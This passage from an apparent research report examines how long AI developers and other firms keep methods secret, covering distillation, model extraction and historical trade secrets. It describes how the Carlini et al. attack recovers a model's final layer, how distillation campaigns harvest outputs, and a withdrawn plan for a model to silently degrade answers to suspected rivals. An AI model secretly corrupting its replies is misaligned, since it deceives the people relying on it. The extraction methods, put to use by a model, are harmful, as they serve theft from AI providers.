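*V* × [*t*^*N* + *α*(1 − *t*^*N*)]

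because it keeps its monopoly only if all *N* people are trustworthy. It could instead license the method to a second firm in advance, which gives it 2*αV* in total, or pay everyone to stay loyal. Loyalty payments cost *αV* per person, so they make sense only if very few people know the secret.

Suppose 20 people know the secret, each is 95% likely to be trustworthy, and a competitor would reduce the value of the business to 30% of *V*. The chance that all 20 are trustworthy is only 36%, so the firm can expect 55% of *V* by trusting them, slightly less than the 60% it would get from licensing. If it divides the work into four modules, with five people on each, it has a 77% chance of keeping any given module secret and can expect 84% of *V*, even if a thief can profit from one module alone. If each module is worthless without the others, a competitor needs an untrustworthy person on each of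 the four. The chance of that is about 0.3%, so the firm can expect to keep almost all of *V*.

The calculation assumes that people working on different modules decide independently whether to betray the firm. Baldwin and Henkel point out that a group of friends or relatives spread across the modules could put the pieces back together. A rival that bought stakes in several suppliers could do the same. They also distinguish dividing production from selling the parts separately. IBM designed its System/360 computer so that customers could attach disk drives and printers from other companies, and many IBM employees left to make them. Michelin separated steel belt production from tyre production and allowed only a few senior managers to know both processes, but it sold customers the finished tyre.

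These histories illustrate the model but don't test it. The model also assumes that courts can't enforce confidentiality and that the market has room for only two firms. Better legal protection would make leaks less likely, and secrecy would be worth less if rivals could discover the method themselves.

Minyuan Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, studied a similar defence in multinational companies. She asked why they were opening research laboratories in countries such as China and India, where the law gave their inventions little protection. In 2002 she interviewed researchers and managers at laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and few seemed worried about theft. Some said that outsiders lacked the knowledge to copy their work. Others saw little reason for anyone to try, because the results had little value without the rest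 of the company's technology. Intel's laboratory, for example, wrote low-level software that ran only on Intel chips. When a project was nearly ready to become a product, a company might watch it more closely or move it out of China.

Zhao then examined the patents of 1,567 American firms. An earlier version of the paper, *Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection* (Zhao 2004), describes a sample of about 227,000 patents and a list of 34 countries with weak protection. Judging by patent citations, firms built on their own inventions from these countries more than on their own inventions from other foreign countries. Firms that did research in these countries also had stronger links among their technologies overall.

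We would expect this if companies deliberately sent abroad the work least useful to outsiders. But citations don't measure theft, and patents, which are public, can't show how well the firms protected what they never patented. The companies also owned these laboratories and could move projects out of them, whereas a company can't take back a design from a supplier's engineers.

An AI developer can easily divide some purchases among suppliers. One data company can write mathematics problems while another writes medical ones, and neither needs to know how the developer will train on them. A custom chip is harder to divide, because its designers must trade off speed, memory and power, and they can do this well only if they know what the chip is for. The developer could still have them design around a published model and keep its newest one secret. Henkel (2012) describes a more general version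 of this approach, in which a company separates the open parts of a system from the proprietary ones so that outsiders can improve the open parts. Separating them would recover some of the outside help that Hanson thought a secretive firm would lose, though only for the open parts.

Splitting a design doesn't stop a supplier from selling an improved product to everyone, and it can make scarcity worse. If a project needs four custom parts and each comes from a single supplier that delivers on time 95% of the time, all four arrive on time only about 81% of the time. Each supplier can also delay the whole project to get a better price. The project could protect itself by finding a second supplier for each part, but then twice as many companies would know what it was building.

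## What can customers and rivals copy from what is sold?

Rivals can learn from a project's sales as well as from its purchases, since they can usually buy the product themselves or talk to someone who has. A sale shows that some result is possible and gives rivals examples of behaviour to imitate. It may also hint at how the seller achieved the result, and occasionally it reveals the method itself.

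Knowing that a result is possible can be enough to bring in competitors. Suppose a research programme costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance can expect to get back only $40 million, so it doesn't start. If a rival then sells a product that does what the programme aimed to do, the company might raise its estimate to 60%, even if it doesn't know how the rival did it. It can now expect to get back $120 million, so it has good reason to start.

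Competitors save more work when they can find hints about how a product was made. If an AI service takes a minute to answer a hard question, they can guess that the system does a lot of computing for each answer. They still have to work out what it computes and how the developer trained it, but they can rule out explanations that don't fit the delay.

### Taking a product apart

A physical product contains much of its own design. The buyer can open it, measure the parts and test the materials without the seller finding out. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting hold of chips, phones or robots and disassembling them. (Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world.)

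Reverse engineering can still be slow. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the next year Stalin ordered a copy. Soviet engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its pieces. This gave them a complete design, but they had to recreate the supply chain behind it. Soviet mills didn't make sheet metal in American thicknesses, so the engineers had to choose substitutes and recalculate weight and strength part by part. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947.

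Examining a chip reveals even less about how it was made. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart the processor of a new Huawei phone and concluded that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process. The examination couldn't show how SMIC had tuned its machines or how many faulty chips it threw away for each good one. A competitor would need to know both to make the chip at a profit.

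An AI service gives buyers less to examine, because the model stays on the seller's machines. A customer sends in text and gets text back. The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and which determine its behaviour, never leave the data centre. (Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can then run and modify those models, but the weights don't include the training data or the code that produced them.)

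A model's outputs can sometimes reveal part of its internals. Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees. A language model picks each word or word fragment by scoring every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table. Every set of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* patterns, and an outsider who collects enough sets can find *h*, the model's width, by counting the independent patterns. The width was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

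The researchers also found the width of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack. The attack didn't recover any of the other layers, and a rival can't run a model with only the last one.

### How distillation works

A rival can imitate what a model does without having its weights, by using distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The rival collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty programs, then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It filters out the bad answers, perhaps by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. It can then test the student and collect more answers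 wherever the student is weak.

The training adjusts the student so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/*n*) × Σ log *q*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is one of the *n* prompts, *yᵢ* is the teacher's answer to it, and *q* is the probability that the student gives the same answer. With enough examples and a large enough student, the quantity is lowest when the student answers these prompts just as the teacher would. But the formula includes only the prompts that somebody sent, and the student may or may not do well on similar ones.

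Distillation transfers behaviour on the kinds of tasks the rival sampled. The rival could end up with an excellent coding model and still not know how to build a better one, because it doesn't learn what data the leader trained on, how the leader rewarded good answers, or which experiments failed. It also doesn't gain the leader's researchers or the computing power to try new ideas.

The teacher can grade the student's answers as well as supply answers to imitate. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that another model could learn from the grades. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and could in principle surpass its teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

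Saved answers are also non-rival, so a team that pays once for the answer to a difficult question can train on it again and again. A former Alibaba engineer made this point in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

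### How much does the student learn?

Early evidence suggested that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its fluent, confident style without much of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the imitators barely improved at tasks that their training data didn't cover well.

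Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On a test of factual questions, the largest model scored 20% before any imitation and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27%, not far behind ChatGPT's 31%.

These results call for caution about later claims that copies equal the originals, since the raters in 2023 also thought they were looking at a match. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

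Student models do much better now, partly because they start out stronger and partly because they can learn from written-out reasoning as well as final answers. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same Qwen model, which has 32 billion weights. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and got rewards for correct answers. The other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems and the copy trained on the R1 examples solved 72.6%. R1 itself, a far larger model, solved 79.8%.

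Imitation therefore brought a small model most of the way to a large one's performance, at least in mathematics. But DeepSeek owned R1, the model being imitated, so it could read all of R1's reasoning and generate as many examples as it liked, which a customer of a closed service usually can't do.

A rival may not need many examples to copy a narrow skill. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained another Qwen model of the same size on reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models on 1,000 carefully chosen questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips and raised the model's score on the same competition from 26.7% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer on a 30-question test. The Qwen model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught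 it to make better use of that training.

A student model can even pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. This generally didn't work when teacher and student started from different models, so a rival that starts from its own model probably won't inherit much beyond what the examples contain.

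The gains from copying a commercial service seem similarly uneven. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls them "very jagged". A lab with no training process for some skill can improve enormously by distilling data from the model that is best at it. Most distillation is more mundane and uses a model to clean up data the lab already has. Many services can do this, so one leader couldn't prevent it by withdrawing its own.

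### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing per answer. It released a few complete chains of reasoning as examples but showed customers only summaries.

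A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with its weights and a paper about how it worked. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while the finished version of o1 scored 79.2%.

Davidson argues that the o1 announcement, with its graph of performance against computing power, was enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek's paper partly supports him. It credits o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning and uses o1 as the standard to reach. OpenAI's graphs also suggested that more spending would keep producing better results, which made an expensive training run easier to justify.

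But DeepSeek still had to find a method. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any worked examples. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, a program checked them, and each answer got a score of

(*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the answer's own reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answers then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. R1-Zero's result on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% in this way. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching systematically through possible next steps. Many outsiders suspected that OpenAI used one or both of these techniques, but DeepSeek couldn't get either to work well enough and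 abandoned them.

DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had published its scoring method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The method adapts an algorithm called PPO, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Davidson also describes R1 as the product of copying and improving on American training techniques. This is true of techniques that Americans had published, but OpenAI hadn't published the recipe for o1.

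So DeepSeek probably learned from the announcement which direction to take, but "much easier" is hard to confirm. OpenAI began selling o1-preview the day it announced the model, so nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from that of the product. The short interval might mean that the hint was extremely useful, or that DeepSeek was already close to the same result.

Distillation could be a third explanation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model included text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected it from the service.

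### How much copying goes on?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies had concentrated on what set Claude apart from other models, mainly coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks independently.

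This much data is cheap by the standards of AI research. At $25 per million tokens (word fragments), 16 million replies averaging 2,000 tokens each would cost $800,000. Long prompts could multiply the bill several times, but leading developers spend billions of dollars a year. The seller earns far less from such a customer than the customer may save.

Copying can also start soon after a new release. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A follower that relies on distillation still needs time to collect answers and train on them, and it can't start on a model the leader hasn't released.

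The reported numbers grew during 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises further figures that Anthropic published in September. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

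| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

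Other American organisations have made similar accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of widely distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

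China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and its embassy in Washington had already denied earlier accusations, TechRadar reported. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who defended distillation as a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back its competitors.

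The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for instance, supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

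DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges in the February report are fewer than a fifth as many as the examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. They could have improved particular skills a good deal but are unlikely to account for most of what its models can do. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges could have had a much broader effect if a large share were useful for training.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance still became one of China's leading AI developers. But it is also one of the country's richest technology companies, and a poorer lab might not have managed this without copying.

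### What sellers can do about it

Sellers can hide the reasoning that makes a model's answers most useful for training another model. When OpenAI did this with o1, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning so that a customer's software can store it and send it back but not read it.

In October 2026 Anthropic said that, according to early results, newer safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data to harvest. It also said distillers extracted 10 to 100 times less reasoning text, EconoTimes reports. These figures are the company's own and measure the data collected, not the quality of the models trained on it. If the same reduction had applied to Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million to 15 million would have remained. Even the lower number is more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1, though exchanges without reasoning may be worth much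 less.

The new safeguards forced some honest customers to rewrite their software, and Anthropic said its filters could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Tom Uren doubts that such efforts will be enough.

A seller could also give suspected competitors worse answers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently intervene in some requests, which it estimated at about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that would corrupt its replies about designing AI chips merely to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Customers who know that a seller may secretly degrade some answers have reason to distrust all of them.

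Willison's example also suggests that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop a rival's engineers from asking the model for help with their own AI research. They can use its advice directly, without training anything on its answers. The better a model becomes at AI research, the more its owner helps competitors by selling them access.

Contracts forbid some copying. OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and an American company would find it hard to enforce one in China. Contracts may not deter domestic rivals either. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its chatbot Grok, according to Benzinga.

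Trade-secret law permits honest reverse engineering but might still prohibit mass copying. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used software to copy millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. A US appeals court held that although anyone could look up a single quote, taking so many might amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. An AI developer could make the same argument against someone who copied millions of its model's answers. Its case would be stronger if the copier had used fraudulent accounts, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. The comparison isn't exact, since the website's quotes came straight from the database, while a model composes new answers.

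Finally, a seller can refuse to deal with a customer it distrusts. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered its users OpenAI's models. OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end the contract on 12 November and would not supply Cursor with future models such as Astra, its most advanced. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. As the seller, OpenAI stood to lose revenue. Google had left Scale AI for a similar reason after Meta bought into it, but Google was a customer and could take its work elsewhere.

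The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports. Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. The deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies haven't described them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind. It relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted to keep such a popular outlet for its models while trying to raise its revenue before going public.

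Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

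## How long have firms and agencies that trade kept their core methods secret?

Two years of secrecy may be enough for a leading AI project if it improves fast enough. It therefore matters how long a method usually stays secret while its owner keeps trading. Economists have asked research managers about this since the 1980s. There are also histories of individual secrets, which are more dramatic than the managers' answers but far fewer.

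### What research managers report

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) analysed the Yale survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated how well each way of protecting an invention worked in their industry, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very well). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported a similar survey of American industrial laboratories, carried out in 1994, which received 1,478 replies. Respondents gave the share of their laboratory's recent inventions that each method had protected effectively.

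| Means of protection | Products, 1983 (out of 7) | Processes, 1983 (out of 7) | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |

In 1983 managers thought secrecy protected processes better than patents did, but protected products less well. A company wants customers to see its products, but it can keep a process inside the factory. An AI developer's training method is a process in this sense, and the model's behaviour is the product.

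Secrecy seems to have become much more important between the 1983 and 1994 surveys. The surveys used different scales, so Cohen and his co-authors compared rankings for large firms in 33 industries that both covered. For products, secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. They didn't know why, but they doubted that the wording of their questions was responsible, partly because Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. In US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015, most firms still called trade secrecy their most important protection.

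The averages cover industries that differ widely. In 1994 one group of chemical companies reported that secrecy protected 76% of their new processes, compared with 58% for semiconductor makers and only 20% in printing and publishing. One communications-equipment manufacturer told the researchers that an advantage of secrecy "is it is cheap". Liebeskind concluded the opposite. Perhaps the manufacturer meant the price of a confidentiality agreement, while Liebeskind meant the work that isolated teams duplicate.

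None of these answers shows how long a secret lasted. A manager could truthfully say that secrecy had protected an invention even if rivals caught up after eighteen months, as long as the company had made its money by then. In the Yale data, industries that rated secrecy highly for protecting their processes also tended to rate lead time highly, which fits the idea that firms mainly use secrets to stay ahead for a while.

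### From leak to copy

The economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly rivals learn of a firm's plans and methods in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Competitors will therefore probably have heard of a three-year project by its halfway point.

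But a rival that understands a method still has to make it work. Respondents to the Yale survey estimated how long a competent competitor would need to duplicate an invention well enough to affect the market. For a major new process without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and less than a year in 22. In four industries, the typical answer was that nobody could copy it in time to matter. For an ordinary unpatented process, a year was enough in 74 industries. In 104 of the 127 industries with usable answers on cost, duplicating a major unpatented process would cost between half and all of what the inventor had spent on research.

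Based on these answers, a major secret process would keep its owner ahead for somewhere between one and four years in most industries. Adding the year a method takes to leak to the one to three years it takes to copy gives two to four years. That sum may be too high, because some managers' estimates of copying time probably already include the time a rival needs to find out how the invention works.

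Mansfield had studied actual copies in an earlier paper with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the original developer and took about 70% as long. At those rates, a rival would need a little over two years and $650 million to match a product that had taken three years and $1 billion. About 60% of the successful patented products in the sample had imitators within four years. The sample is small, though, and it contains only products, which are easier to study from outside than processes.

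Even openly published knowledge takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long firms take to build on one another's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has done and published its own research, so the firm must have learned of the idea earlier. Still, a leader could keep part of its lead for some time after its secret gets out.

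All of these figures are decades old, and most come from manufacturing. AI developers can copy a new idea in software without building a factory, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after the o1 preview came out, so one to four years may be too long an estimate for AI.

### Bessemer's bronze powder

Henry Bessemer, later famous for cheap steel, made his first fortune from bronze powder, the fine brass flakes in gold paint. Around 1840 he noticed that London shops charged several shillings an ounce for powder that craftsmen in Nuremberg made by hand, though the brass in it cost very little. He studied the powder and designed steam-powered machines to make it.

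Bessemer kept his powder-making machines secret because a British patent would have lasted 14 years and made their design public. He couldn't build them alone, so he ordered the parts from engineering firms in different towns and assembled them himself at a house in St Pancras. His wife's three brothers ran the works with him. He bought brass, coal and machine parts on the open market and sold the powder to anyone who wanted it, but he let no outsider see the machines.

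The secrecy worked for about forty years, nearly three times the life of a patent. No theft or betrayal seems to have ended it, but the price of the powder appears to have fallen a long way in that time, so the secret probably became much less profitable. Most of the story comes from Bessemer's autobiography, published in 1905, and he had good reason to present himself favorably.

Like the leader in the worked example, he had reached the limit of the market for gold paint, so he never came close to outgrowing the economy. He spent some of the profits on experiments with steel.

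Bessemer patented his steel process, announced it in 1856 and sold licences to ironmasters, who soon found that the metal was brittle. Robert Mushet, a metallurgist with no part in the business, showed that adding iron rich in manganese cured much of the problem. In Sweden, Göran Göransson got good results with purer iron. Hanson objected to UberTool because a secretive firm gives up this kind of help. Bessemer's powder machines already worked when he hid them, so he risked losing much less help than a project that hides an unfinished method.

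### Two secrets of the codebreakers

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, buys computers and electricity and hires mathematicians, but it doesn't sell its methods. For centuries, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key first, and an eavesdropper might intercept it. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, wrote a paper arguing that people could in principle communicate secretly without agreeing on a key first. He didn't know how, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in November 1973.

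The version that became famous is almost the same as Cocks's. In a toy example, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, which also happens to be 3. To send the message 4, anyone can cube it to get 64 and divide by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily work out that the right power is 7. Nobody has found a practical way to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product with an ordinary computer.

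GCHQ told its American counterpart, the NSA, about the work but otherwise kept it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea, along with a method that another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, had found two years earlier. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found their version of Cocks's method. None of them knew about GCHQ's work, which the agency revealed only in December 1997.

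By one measure, GCHQ kept its public-key method secret for 24 years. But a rival can benefit from a method even if someone else found it first, and GCHQ and its ally had this one to themselves for less than four years. GCHQ got little out of those years because computers were too slow to make the method practical. Outsiders built an industry on it, and online shopping still depends on public-key methods.

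A second secret from the same decade lasted much longer. By 1974, IBM's team had discovered what academics later called differential cryptanalysis while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. In this method, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. In a perfect cipher, the differences between them would look random, but in a real one some turn up too often, which gives clues to the key.

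IBM's team designed the cipher to resist the attack. The NSA already knew about the attack and persuaded the team not to publish it or explain the design. The full DES standard was public, including its central tables of numbers, and many outsiders tried to work out why IBM had chosen those numbers. Some suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in them.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, 16 years after IBM discovered it. They found that small changes to the tables could make the cipher much weaker. Experts had been examining the tables for 13 years without recognising that they were designed to resist this attack. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack all along.

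Even with the attack, breaking full DES took about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. That is 512 times fewer than the up to 2⁵⁶ keys an attacker would otherwise have to try, but getting anyone to encrypt so many messages would have been hard. The secret was therefore more useful for designing ciphers than for breaking DES.

The agencies lost much of their advantage when cryptography became an ordinary academic subject. Very few outsiders were in a position to rediscover the agencies' methods in 1970, but hundreds were by 1990. When the US government needed a replacement for DES, it held an open competition, and two Belgian cryptographers won it in 2000.

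### A hedge fund with a size limit

James Simons, a mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker in the 1960s, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies. Its main fund, Medallion, opened in 1988. Its computers search past prices and other data for patterns, and buy or sell when they predict a small, brief price movement. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman estimated that Medallion had earned about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees over three decades.

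Renaissance has always depended on outsiders. It buys data and computers, borrows from banks and trades on public exchanges, and brokers see at least some of its orders. Inside the firm, researchers share most of their work with each other. They can also invest in the firm's Medallion fund, which gives them a strong reason to stay.

That hasn't always been enough. In the early 2000s two researchers left Renaissance for a competitor, Millennium Management, and Renaissance sued. According to Zuckerman, Millennium paid $20 million to settle. Renaissance kept making extraordinary returns, so whatever the two men took didn't destroy its advantage.

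Renaissance has protected its methods for 38 years, but those methods have changed over time. A pattern in prices tends to fade as more traders exploit it, so the firm has to keep finding new ones. Its lead has lasted because its researchers replace old secrets about as quickly as those secrets lose their value. An AI project could do the same, in which case the age of its oldest secret would hardly matter.

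Renaissance has kept its Medallion fund at roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits, because the fund's trades move prices against it, and with too much money it would wipe out the small price movements it profits from. If Medallion could earn 39% a year at any size, $10 billion would grow to about $269 billion in ten years and $7.2 trillion in twenty, more than the whole hedge-fund industry manages. The firm also runs larger funds for outside investors, which use slower strategies and have done far worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76% before fees, while the largest of these funds lost about a fifth of its value.

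This makes Renaissance a poor guide to how large a secretive AI project could become. A trading pattern earns less on each extra dollar invested, but a better training method works just as well as the project adds chips. A shortage of chips or customers would eventually limit the AI project, but perhaps not until it was very large.

### When outsiders learn to look inside

A secret can also end because outsiders get better at analysing what its owner sells. The economic historian Petra Moser studied this in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (2007), using records of more than 7,000 British and American inventions at four world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. The records include inventions without patents, which made up 89% of the British exhibits at the 1851 fair in London.

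Inventors mostly took out patents where rivals could easily work out how an invention was made. Rivals could learn a good deal from looking at a machine on display, but in 1851 a chemist often couldn't tell how a competitor had made a dye, or even exactly what was in it. Chemical analysis then improved, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869. Moser compared changes in patenting across industries over the same period and found a significant shift toward patents in chemicals relative to other industries. She argues that this happened because chemists could no longer rely on secrecy.

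The comparison accounts for anything that affected every industry, such as cheaper patents. It doesn't rule out other causes specific to chemistry, such as the laboratories that large companies were setting up. But if Moser is right, a company could lose its secret without making any mistake, because its rivals had better instruments for analyzing the same product.

An AI developer that sells access to its models faces a similar danger, because its customers keep the answers they buy and somebody may later invent a way to learn more from them. OpenAI could block the attack that recovered a model's final layer, but it couldn't take back answers that customers had already saved.

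### Leaks that need no sale

Even a project that sold nothing would lose some staff, and they could take its methods with them. Britain had banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and its manufacturers from exporting textile machines. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America with the designs memorized. Within about two years he had rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island.

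Managers in the Yale survey gave hiring a rival's researchers an average score of about 4 out of 7 as a way of learning about its technology, well below doing one's own research, which scored about 5. But in a group of 43 industries, hiring scored 5.1 for new processes, higher than any other method. The survey measured how much firms learned, and doesn't separate stolen plans from general skill, which employees may lawfully take with them. For example, Nick Patterson, the mathematician who told Cocks about Ellis's problem at GCHQ, later worked for Renaissance, where he could be useful without revealing any British secrets.

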